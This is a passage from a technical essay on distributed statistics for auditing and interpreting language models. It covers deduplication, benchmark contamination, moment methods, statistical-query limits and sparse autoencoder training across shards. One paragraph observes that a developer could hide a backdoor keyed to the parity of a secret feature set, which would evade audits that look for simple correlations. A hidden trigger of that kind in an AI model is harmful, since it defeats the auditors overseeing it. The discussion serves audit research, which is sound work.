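Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ sums the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a billion tokens, each matrix in the middle expression has $10^{18}$ entries. The expression on the right needs only covariances and a cross-covariance, which together take 1.2 gigabytes at a width of 10,000. Linear CKA can therefore be computed from sums collected in one pass over the data. But each shard must run both models on its examples, because two parties that each run one model can't obtain $X^\top Y$ by adding their separate totals.

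Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with a nonlinear similarity, often $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which does not split into a finite number of terms. Computing it exactly takes all pairs. Random Fourier features approximate it with $M$ explicit coordinates,

$$\varphi_j(x) = \sqrt{2/M}\,\cos(\omega_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where the $\omega_j$ are random Gaussian vectors with variance $1/\sigma^2$ per coordinate and the $b_j$ are random angles. The inner product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ equals the kernel on average, so the shards can compute linear CKA on these features. *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features* (2015) explains that the method works for any bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on the difference $x - x'$.

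The random vectors don't depend on the data, and *Large-Scale Approximate Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2015) notes that a machine can regenerate them from a saved seed, so shards only need to share the seed to use the same vectors. According to the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), $M$ is often larger than the width of the data but much smaller than the number of examples. With $M = 20{,}000$, each matrix takes 1.6 gigabytes. The shards must also agree on $\sigma$ in advance. Analysts often set it from the median distance between examples, which is itself a pairwise statistic, but they could estimate that median from a public sample.

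### Duplicates and near-duplicates

The results of a search for one fixed query's nearest neighbour are easy to merge, because each shard returns its best match and the central server keeps the closest. But finding the nearest neighbour of every example requires comparing examples across all shards.

Hashing can estimate the number of exact duplicate pairs without comparing documents. Each shard hashes its documents into $B$ shared buckets and sends the count for each bucket. If the counts for bucket $b$ add up to $c_b$, then $\sum_b c_b(c_b-1)/2$ pairs share a bucket. These include every pair of identical documents, plus each pair of different documents with probability $1/B$. With a billion documents and a billion buckets, about 500 million pairs collide by accident. If duplicates are rare, this number has a standard deviation of only about 22,000, so subtracting its expected value gives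 a good estimate of the number of duplicate pairs. The table of counts takes 4 gigabytes. It doesn't identify the duplicates, so the shards have to exchange a code for every document to remove them.

Finding near-duplicates requires a hash that similar documents are likely to share. MinHash treats a document as a set of short word sequences, assigns each sequence a pseudo-random number, and keeps the smallest. Two documents have the same minimum with probability equal to their Jaccard similarity $J$, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. This is because every sequence in the union is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the minima match exactly when that sequence is in both documents.

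*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) applies this method to 298,102 historical Polish documents, which form about 44 billion pairs. The researchers computed 64 minima per document and divided them into eight bands of eight. They compared two documents only if all eight minima in some band matched, which has probability

$$1 - (1 - J^8)^8.$$

This is 0.99 at $J = 0.9$, 0.77 at $J = 0.8$ and 0.03 at $J = 0.5$. The method avoids almost all comparisons of dissimilar documents, but it misses 23% of pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.8, the researchers' threshold for duplicates. It also can't match a clean transcription with an error-filled scan of another edition, because the two share few exact word sequences.

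The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for a language model's training data. The pipeline first removes exact duplicates by hashing, then uses MinHash to find candidate near-duplicates and checks them by counting the token edits between the two texts. It sometimes skips this check for very long documents and highly repetitive groups, which is faster but wrongly removes some documents.

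### Benchmark contamination

A model's benchmark score is misleading if the test questions were in its training data. Checking for this means comparing the training data with the benchmark, which is small and fixed. An auditor can therefore copy the benchmark to every shard and search each one separately, without comparing shards with each other. This approach can't be used directly if the auditor wants to keep the test secret.

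The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. Because the threshold is a share of the test item, not of the document, the pipeline still catches a question inside a long document. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) builds a searchable index of internet-scale text and uses it for a regularly updated contamination bulletin. Exact counts from separate indexes can be added if no document is split between them.

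Exact matching misses reworded questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-scale text for similar sequences and finds pairs that differ only in a number, such as "Alice has 8 pens" and "Alice has 5 pens". *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares the embedding of each benchmark item with embeddings of a sample of the training data for Olmo 3, an open language model. It then uses a language model to assess a sample of the closest matches.

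Finding the closest matches is another top-$k$ merge, but judging them introduces errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled exact or equivalent, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one programming problem was a subset of the other.

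## What sums cannot reveal

Two sets of activations can have the same covariance but lie along different directions, just as two sets of gradients can have the same total Fisher matrix but different natural components. For example, the points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have mean zero and covariance $I/2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rotating them by 45 degrees changes neither, so no method that uses only means and covariances can distinguish the two datasets.

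The same ambiguity exists in any number of dimensions. Suppose each activation is $x = As$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions that generate the data and the coefficients $s$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The covariance is then $AA^\top$. For any rotation $Q$, the directions $AQ$ give the same covariance, since $AQQ^\top A^\top = AA^\top$, so we can't tell $A$ from $AQ$ using the covariance alone. This matters for interpretability because many researchers expect a model's concepts to be sparse directions, with only a few active on any token. In the first dataset, the axes are the sparse directions, since each point uses only one of them.

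### Fourth moments

The average of $x_1^4$ differs between the two datasets. It is $1/2$ for the points on the axes and $1/4$ for the points on the diagonals. For a unit vector $u$ at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the average over the first dataset is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u \cdot x)^4\bigr] = \frac{3 + \cos 4\theta}{8},$$

which is largest exactly when $u$ lies along an axis. An analyst can compute it for every $u$ from the totals of five products, $x_1^4$, $x_1^3x_2$, $x_1^2x_2^2$, $x_1x_2^3$ and $x_2^4$. Shards can add these totals, so in principle a one-pass sum is enough to recover sparse directions.

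The difficulty is the size of the table of all fourth-order products. At a width of 7,168, it has about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ entries and takes up over 10 petabytes at four bytes each. Storing each distinct product only once reduces this to $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or 440 terabytes. The raw activations take up less space than that for datasets of up to about 15 billion tokens.

Repeated sums avoid the table, as in the power method for eigenvectors. For a trial direction $w$, the shards return the total of $x\,(w \cdot x)^3$, which becomes the next trial direction. On the first dataset, starting from $(2,1)$ gives a multiple of $(8,1)$ and then a multiple of $(512,1)$, which is almost exactly on the axis.

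FastICA, a popular algorithm for independent component analysis (ICA), uses an update of this kind with a correction term. ICA first whitens the data and then looks for the directions in which it is least Gaussian. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, analysed how many samples this takes when only one direction is non-Gaussian. With unlimited computing power, the number must grow in proportion to the width $d$, but efficient algorithms need about $d^2$ samples. FastICA needs about $d^4$ to find the direction in its first step. At a width of 7,168, ignoring constants, $d^2$ is 51 million and $d^4$ is again $2.6 \times 10^{15}$. FastICA can need fewer samples on real data. On patches of photographs, which are strongly non-Gaussian, it found a direction using on the order of $d^2$ samples.

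Outliers are an even bigger problem for fourth moments than for covariances. In the earlier example of a document with one very long activation at the start, the first token accounts for 91% of the squared total and 99.999% of the fourth-power total. Ricci and colleagues note that practitioners prefer functions that grow more slowly, such as $\log\cosh(w \cdot x)$. But these functions are not polynomials, so no finite set of moments gives their average for every $w$, and the shards must compute a new sum for each trial direction.

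### Learning a dictionary from moments

A sparse dictionary usually has more directions than the activations have dimensions. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, prove that moments can be enough even then. They model an example as $y = Ax + e$, where the columns $a_1, \dots, a_m$ of $A$ are the dictionary, $x$ is sparse and $e$ is noise. For a high enough even power $q$, the average of $(u \cdot y)^q$ is close to

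$$\sum_{i=1}^m (a_i \cdot u)^q,$$

up to scale. Their algorithm recovers the directions approximately from a noisy version of this polynomial, a problem known as tensor decomposition.

The proof requires that the dictionary be at most a constant factor larger than the number of dimensions $n$, and that no two directions be strongly active together too often. Any product of coefficients that contains an odd power, such as $x_i x_j$ or $x_i^3 x_j$, must also average to zero. Under these conditions, the algorithm runs in polynomial time even when far more than $\sqrt{n}$ directions are active at once. Earlier methods with comparable assumptions were limited to $\sqrt{n}$ active directions.

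The assumption about odd powers doesn't fit SAE latents, which are typically nonnegative. Barak and colleagues suggest subtracting one example from another to make each coefficient symmetric around zero. This can be done within a shard, but the average of $x_i x_j$ is then twice the covariance of the two coefficients. That is zero only if the coefficients are uncorrelated, and concepts in text often occur together.

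Some dictionaries cannot be recovered by any method, additive or not. For example, if two directions are always active together, with independent Gaussian coefficients of equal variance, rotating the pair within its plane does not change the distribution of the data.

Barak and colleagues describe their algorithm as efficient "only in the theoretical/asymptotic sense". It may need moments of order well above four, and at a width of 7,168 even the table of sixth-order moments has about $10^{23}$ entries. SAE training instead fits the dictionary over many rounds.

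### Totals that are hard to use

A finishing step may be intractable even when the total is small and contains all the relevant information. Montanari's *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (2018) gives an example with $p$ binary variables in a network. Each variable has $k$ neighbours and tends to differ from them, with strength $\beta$. Variable $i$ also has a bias $\theta_i$ towards 1. The analyst knows the network and $\beta$, and wants to estimate the biases from many independent examples.

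The averages of the $p$ variables are sufficient statistics, so the rest of the data carries no more information about the biases. Yet Montanari proves that for $k \ge 3$ and $\beta$ above a certain threshold, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the biases from the averages in every such network, unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists believe that RP = NP, since it would give efficient randomised algorithms for a large class of problems that appear hard. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains hard even with exact averages. An efficient algorithm for the biases would also give an efficient way to approximate the model's normalising constant, which earlier work had proved hard.

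With access to the examples, the task is easy. For each variable $i$, the analyst takes only the examples in which all its neighbours are 0, and counts how often the variable itself is 1 and how often it is 0. If these counts are $N_1$ and $N_0$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = \log\frac{N_1}{N_0} - 2\beta k.$$

These counts are also additive statistics, and there are only $2p$ of them. The task became intractable because the analyst added up the wrong function, which a statistician's usual advice would have led them to choose.

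### Statistical queries and parity

For some problems, no choice of function helps unless the averages are extremely precise. In the statistical query model, introduced by Michael Kearns, a learner chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and a function that maps one example to a value between $-1$ and $1$. The learner receives some number within $\tau$ of the function's true average. An average computed from $N$ random examples also has an error, of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$.

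The standard hard problem is parity, where the label of an $n$-bit input is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. For example, if there are three bits and the hidden subset contains the first and third, the label is 1 when exactly one of those two bits is 1. On random inputs, the parity of any wrong subset, including any single bit in this example, agrees with the label exactly half the time. An average that compares the label with one subset's parity therefore reveals almost nothing unless that subset is the right one. Reyzin gives a general lower bound of $(2^n\tau^2 - 1)/2$ queries, where $\tau$ is the error allowed in each average. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, this is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ queries.

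However, a few individual examples are enough to find the hidden subset. In the three-bit case, the inputs 110, 010 and 011 have labels 1, 0 and 1. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Modulo 2, the examples give $s_1 + s_2 = 1$, $s_2 = 0$ and $s_2 + s_3 = 1$, so the subset contains the first and third bits. For 100 bits, the same method, Gaussian elimination, usually finds the subset from slightly more than 100 random examples.

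Parity also has a small mergeable summary. Each shard can reduce its equations to at most $n$ independent ones, and the centre can pool these and reduce them again. For 100 bits, a summary takes less than 1.3 kilobytes, however many examples the shard holds. But a single wrong label can ruin the solution, whereas methods based on statistical queries can be adapted to tolerate random label errors.

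*On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (Feldman and Ghazi, 2017) studies averages over groups of examples. In one problem, a learner must identify a hidden line in a $p \times p$ grid, with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, for any distribution of the examples. Two points determine a line, and queries about pairs of examples solve the problem with complexity of order $\log p$, whereas queries about single examples require complexity at least of order $p^{1/4}$. Some pairwise averages are easier to replace, such as the probability that two random examples are identical, which can be estimated from single-example queries in much the same way as the hashed counts of duplicates.

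### Does the limit apply to training?

Gradient training is a series of statistical queries, since each coordinate of a gradient is an average over examples. The parity limit therefore applies to repeated sums as well as one-pass sums, as long as the averages are imprecise. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, work out how imprecise they have to be. Let $b$ be the number of examples in a batch and $\rho$ the rounding error of the gradient, on a scale where its entries lie between $-1$ and $1$. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, gradient training can learn only what statistical queries can. If $b\rho < 1/8$, it can simulate any method that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.

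For a batch of a million examples, the second condition requires about 23 bits of precision. At that precision, a gradient can reveal individual examples, because changing one example can change the average by more than the rounding error. The result relies on specially constructed models, and it doesn't show that ordinary SAE training would solve parity.

This limit rarely matters for current methods. Reyzin lists PCA, ICA, k-means and gradient descent among the methods with a statistical query version, and Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing among the few without one. But a developer could hide a backdoor that activates only when an odd number of input features in a secret set are on. On random inputs, its activation would not correlate with any single feature or any set smaller than the secret one.

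### When one round is not enough

Some problems are easy to solve with many rounds of sums but extremely hard with one. *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) proves this for linear classifiers, which include linear probes. Each of $N$ users holds one labelled example and sends a server a message with enough random noise to hide most of what the example contains. This guarantee is called local differential privacy, and the parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much a message may reveal. In a one-round protocol, the server must choose all its requests before it sees any reply.

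The examples have margin $\gamma$ if some weight vector classifies them all correctly and the cosine of its angle with every example is at least $\gamma$ in size. For any $\gamma \le 1/4$, any $r$ between 0 and 1, and at least $\gamma^{-2-2r/5}$ dimensions, suppose a one-round protocol has an expected error of at most $1/2 - \gamma^{1-r}$ on every such problem. It then needs

$$N \ge e^{-2\varepsilon}\exp\bigl(C\gamma^{-2r/5}\bigr)$$

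users, where $C$ depends only on $r$. The required error is only slightly better than guessing. With about $1/\gamma^2$ rounds, a polynomial number of users is enough to reach any chosen error.

In the hard cases, each input has two halves. The majority of the bits in one half gives the correct label, and the majority in the other half almost always gives the wrong one. Dagan and Feldman hide this pattern with random sign changes, then make the moments of the two halves match almost exactly. A learner that fixes its queries in advance then can't tell which half gives the correct label, but an adaptive learner can try a classifier, see where it fails and correct it.

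The same difficulty arises without privacy if messages are short. In one round, either the bits per example must grow at least as fast as about $\gamma^{-0.39}$, or the number of examples must be exponential.

The bound does not apply to least-squares regression or PCA, because low-order moments are enough to solve them. It does apply to some smooth, convex losses, but logistic regression is less difficult than those. A polynomial can approximate its loss, and the number of examples a one-round private method needs grows only slightly faster than polynomially as the target error shrinks. Training a logistic probe usually takes many rounds, but finding a good approximation might not.

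The theorem also doesn't cover a shard that holds millions of examples and sends long, exact totals. Efficient one-round methods exist when the server has public unlabelled data, which an auditor of language models may well have. Without such data, the known methods use a number of rounds that grows polynomially with $1/\gamma$, and Dagan and Feldman leave open whether a few rounds would be enough.

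Larger or more precise totals can sometimes replace extra rounds. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study parity when the hidden subset has $k$ of $D$ bits. They construct a network whose gradients identify the subset in one round. With low precision, the network needs on the order of $D^{k-1}$ neurons, but if the squared error is about $D^{-(k-1)}$ or smaller, a number of neurons proportional to $k$ is enough. For three hidden bits among 1,000, $D^{k-1}$ is a million.

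Checking a result that took many rounds of queries can take just one round. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), the party that ran the analysis publishes the answer to every query. If the algorithm is deterministic, a verifier can replay it with these answers to recover all $K$ queries, then check the answers in one batch on separate data. The verifier needs only about $\log(K)/\tau^2$ samples, while the original analysis needs about $\sqrt{K}/\tau^2$ because its later queries depend on earlier answers and can overfit the data.

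The published answers can still be large. Training a probe with 10,000 weights for 1,000 rounds produces $10^7$ answers, or 40 megabytes at four bytes each. Training an SAE with a billion weights for 100,000 rounds produces $10^{14}$ answers, or 400 terabytes.

### Rare features

Suppose activations have variance 1 in every direction, and on one token in a million a feature adds 10 units along a unit vector $v$. It raises the variance along $v$ by about

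$$10^{-6} \times 10^2 = 0.0001.$$

The variance along $v$ is then 1.0001. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't increase the feature's share, and in real activations the variance differs between directions by far more than 0.0001. The fourth moment is more sensitive, since the feature adds about $10^{-6} \times 10^4 = 0.01$ to it, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. That would be easy to detect along $v$ in a billion tokens if the other activations were exactly Gaussian, but they are not.

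An analyst who knows $v$ can find the feature by counting the tokens with $v \cdot x > 6$. Among a billion tokens, about 1,000 contain the feature, and nearly all of them exceed this threshold. If the other activations are Gaussian, only about one of the remaining tokens does. Heavier tails would cause more false alarms and call for a higher threshold. Like the covariance, the count is additive, and it works because its $\phi$ is nonzero almost only on tokens that contain the feature.

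An analyst with examples of the feature can estimate $v$ by a difference of means. At a width of 7,168, the average of 1,000 examples has a random error of length about $\sqrt{7168/1000} \approx 2.7$. For a signal of length 10, this error puts the estimate about 15 degrees from the true direction.

Targeted sampling helps when the analyst knows roughly where a feature occurs but has no examples. If the feature occurs in one in a million tokens overall, but only in chemistry texts, which make up a thousandth of all tokens, its rate in those texts is one in a thousand, and it adds 0.1 to the variance along $v$ instead of 0.0001. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies this idea by training SAEs on a particular subject area to find its rare concepts without a dictionary of billions of latents.

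An auditor can estimate how often a rare output occurs by making it more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's activations towards unsafe text and reweights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. Seeing 100 cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about 100 million ordinary samples. If steering raises the rate to one in a hundred, 10,000 samples are enough, although very uneven weights would make the estimate less precise. The weighted total is still a sum over samples, so an auditor can split the work across shards.

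Reweighting fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) therefore fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output. Its first such method treats uncorrelated parts of the final activation as independent, but they may still be dependent. In the example of the four points on the axes, the coordinates are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent gives the point $(1,1)$ a probability of $1/16$, although it never occurs.

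## Repeated sums with shared state: sparse dictionary learning

A sparse dictionary could in principle be recovered from moment tables collected in one pass over the data, but these tables are too large to store, so researchers learn the dictionary iteratively. They start from random directions, measure how well these rebuild the activations, adjust them slightly, and repeat up to hundreds of thousands of times. Each adjustment needs only a sum over the data, but it changes the function summed in the next step.

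### One training step

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation $x$ of width $d$ into $m$ latent activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Column $w_j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $j$, and $m$ is usually several times $d$. In the original design, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the loss charges for the values that remain:

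$$L(x;\theta) = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on latent activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, training usually holds every decoder column at unit length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making fewer latents active. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

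At the start of a training step, every shard has the same weights. Each shard runs its share of a batch through the SAE and computes gradients. With the original loss, one token adds $2(\hat x - x)z^\top$ to the gradient for $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. For each active latent $j$, it adds

$$\bigl(2\,w_j \cdot (\hat x - x) + \lambda\bigr)\,x$$

to the gradient for that latent's encoder weights, and it adds nothing for inactive latents. The centre adds up the contributions, moves the weights a small step against the total, and sends the new weights out. Within a step, then, the gradient is an additive statistic. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient by a nonlinear rule, so the centre has to add the shards' gradients before it applies the optimiser.

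The gradients a shard sends soon add up to more data than the activations. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained SAEs on a billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which takes about 244,000 steps. One of their SAEs for GPT-2 Small had 12,288 latents and about 19 million weights, so its gradient takes up 75 megabytes. A shard that sent one gradient per step would send 18 terabytes, six times the size of the activations for all one billion tokens.

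### Where the coupling comes from

Training needs many rounds because the set of active latents depends on the weights. If a group of tokens always activated the same latents, each token's reconstruction would be a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and the group's loss would depend on the data only through the token count and the sums of $x$ and $xx^\top$. An autoencoder whose latents are all active on every token has only one such group, so it can learn only from the mean and covariance. With 32 active latents out of 12,288, there are about $10^{95}$ possible groups, and tokens move between them as the weights change.

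The loss is also non-convex, so the result depends on where training starts. If a loss is convex, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Swapping two latents of an SAE, along with their encoder and decoder weights, doesn't change its output, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes the two latents identical, which usually makes the SAE worse. Mairal, Bach and colleagues point out in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) that classical dictionary learning is also non-convex, because the problem is convex in the dictionary for fixed codes and in the codes for a fixed dictionary, but not in both together. Two parties who want to reproduce each other's SAE must therefore agree on the starting weights and the order of the batches as well as the data.

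Unused latents also make shards depend on one another. A latent that never activates gets no gradient, so it can't recover by itself. Barez and colleagues report that such dead latents can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for more than 20 consecutive batches. An extra loss term then trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the active latents missed.

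This term is a sum over tokens if all shards use the same list of dead latents, which can be compiled from activation counts. With separate lists, a latent that responds only to medical text would be listed as dead on every shard without medical text, and training on those shards would pull it towards something else. Even a shared list can wrongly include rare latents. Twenty batches of 8,192 tokens contain about 164,000 tokens, and a latent that activates on one token in a million has an 85% chance of not activating on any of them.

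An older remedy restarts dead latents from examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. A top-$k$ merge across shards can find the worst examples. But if the new direction is a copy of one example, a single party's activation goes directly into the shared dictionary.

### BatchTopK: tokens that compete

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, although some tokens carry more information than others. BatchTopK instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

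Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 1$. The first token's candidate activations are 5 and 4, and the second token's are 3 and 1. TopK keeps the 5 and the 3. BatchTopK keeps the 5 and the 4, so the second token gets no active latents. If the tokens are on different shards, neither shard's data is enough to determine which latents to keep. So even when the weights are fixed, the gradient is not a sum of a fixed function of each token.

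One more exchange between shards in every step fixes this. The shards merge lists of their largest values to find the cut-off $\tau$, the smallest value that survives in the whole batch. Each shard then applies $\tau$, and they add up their gradients as before. For a batch of 4,096 tokens with $k = 32$, a list has at most 131,072 values and takes up half a megabyte, far less than the gradient. The main drawback is the delay from the extra exchange.

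Alternatively, each shard could apply BatchTopK to its own part of the batch, but that changes the objective. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK as a separate penalty on activity for each token, and BatchTopK as a single penalty for the whole batch. Applying BatchTopK within each shard would set a separate penalty for each shard. A shard of dense legal contracts and a shard of short greetings would then get the same number of active latents per token on average.

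Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold after training, so each token's latents no longer depend on other tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, with exact selection during training and a threshold afterwards.

It's unclear whether the extra exchange is worthwhile. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average number of active latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that both methods explained 89.2% of the variance on GPT-2 with 64 active latents. Parties who want to avoid the second exchange may lose little by using TopK.

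### Two matrices that add up

Mairal and colleagues' algorithm keeps more from each example than a gradient does. For an activation $x$ and the current dictionary $D$, it finds the sparse code $\alpha$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D\alpha\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$, where $\|\alpha\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. It then adds the result to two running totals:

$$A = \sum_i \alpha_i\alpha_i^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i x_i\alpha_i^\top.$$

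The new dictionary minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(D^\top D A) - \mathrm{Tr}(D^\top B)$, with no column longer than 1. This is a least-squares fit that reconstructs the activations from their codes. Once the codes are fixed, the $A$ and $B$ from each shard can be added together, and a final step computes the dictionary from the totals.

But the codes can become wrong as the directions change. Suppose two latents have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and only one can be active at a time. The activation $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ has inner products of 0.8 and 0.6 with these directions, so it is assigned to the first latent with code 0.8. If the second direction later moves to $(0.6, 0.8)$, its inner product with $x$ becomes 0.96, and $x$ should be assigned to the second latent instead. But $A$ and $B$ still contain the old assignment, which keeps pulling the first direction towards $x$. Correcting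 this would require $x$ itself, and the totals don't preserve individual examples.

The algorithm can reuse codes computed for earlier dictionaries because the dictionary changes less and less. An old code can only overestimate the loss, since the best code for the current dictionary does at least as well. Mairal and colleagues prove that this overestimate goes to zero in the limit, and that the dictionary converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves it to first order, though a better dictionary may exist elsewhere.

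The totals $A$ and $B$ were small for the image dictionaries of 2009, which had a few hundred directions. For 131,072 latents at a width of 4,096, $A$ takes 69 gigabytes and $B$ takes 2, compared with 4.3 for an SAE gradient. Finding each code also requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas an SAE's encoder needs only one matrix multiplication and a selection.

### Why separately trained dictionaries cannot be averaged

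It would be much simpler if each shard could train its own dictionary and the centre could average them. But the order of the latents is arbitrary. Let $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$, and suppose two shards learn

$$D_1 = [e_1, e_2], \qquad D_2 = [e_2, e_1].$$

The shards' dictionaries contain the same directions, and each rebuilds every point in the plane exactly. Their average has two identical columns, both equal to $(e_1 + e_2)/2$, so it can rebuild only points on the diagonal. The closest it gets to $(1,0)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

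Classical dictionary learning allows negative codes, so opposite signs can also cancel, as they do when eigenvectors are averaged. Most SAEs avoid this because their latent activations can't be negative.

Researchers in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data, have therefore tried to match the directions before averaging them. In *Personalized Dictionary Learning for Heterogeneous Datasets* (2023), Liang, Al Kontar and colleagues assume that every party's dictionary contains some directions common to all parties and some of its own. Each party first learns a dictionary alone and sends it to a server. The server arranges the dictionaries in a row and links every direction in one to every direction in the next. The length of each link is the distance between the two directions, ignoring sign. The server then finds the shortest path through all the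 dictionaries, which gives it one similar direction from each. It averages these, removes them and searches again until it has found all the common directions. In later rounds, the parties refine their dictionaries and send only the common part for averaging.

The guarantee for the matching step requires that directions within a dictionary be nearly perpendicular and that no direction lie close to a private direction of every party. The starting dictionaries must also be accurate. The theorem requires $\sum_i \varepsilon_i < 1/4$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error in any direction of party $i$'s starting dictionary. For ten parties, these largest errors must average less than 1.5 degrees. By comparison, SAE researchers commonly count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Separately trained SAEs are far from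 meeting the theorem's conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar path search to brain scans from 370 people at four sites, in *Personalized Federated Dictionary Learning for Modeling Heterogeneity in Multi-site fMRI Data*. They align the dictionaries only at the start, then average the directions the sites share in each round. To justify aligning only once, they prove that reordering the starting dictionary reorders every later dictionary in the same way. The proof compares two runs on the same data, so it doesn't guarantee that sites with different data stay aligned. Their method also penalises directions that aren't perpendicular, but an SAE dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular.

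### What averaging does to features

Federated averaging avoids the matching problem by giving every party the same weights at the start of each round. The parties then train locally, and the server averages the results. This works less well when the parties' data differs. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) examines what goes wrong inside the averaged model. Its experiments used image classifiers, not SAEs, so the findings apply to dictionaries only by analogy.

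Ten parties trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, for 100 rounds. The averaged model was 68.3% accurate when every party had similar data, but only 43.1% accurate when the classes were divided very unevenly among the parties. A linear probe on the second model's last hidden layer reached 64.7%, so the features still held most of the information about the classes, but the output layer no longer mapped them to the classes correctly. Retraining only the output layer on 200 class-balanced images raised accuracy to 53.3%.

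The researchers also trained one sparse dictionary on both models, and 2,021 of its 2,048 concepts (98.7%) were active in both. This is weaker evidence than the probe, because joint training favours concepts that serve both models, and a concept counted as shared if it was more than trivially active in each. An averaged SAE could fail in a similar way if its decoder kept useful directions that its encoder no longer detected, but the researchers didn't test this.

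### How much of a dictionary is reproducible

SAEs trained on the same data don't learn identical dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the latents of the two SAEs to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

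About 30% of the latents were shared between training runs for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. The unmatched latents tended to activate rarely, but many had clear interpretations, so a single training run misses concepts that another would find.

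Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights, and measured how often each latent reappeared. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and this matching rule ignores the encoder.

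The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to fragments of words. The researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but losing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction much less. More data didn't eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

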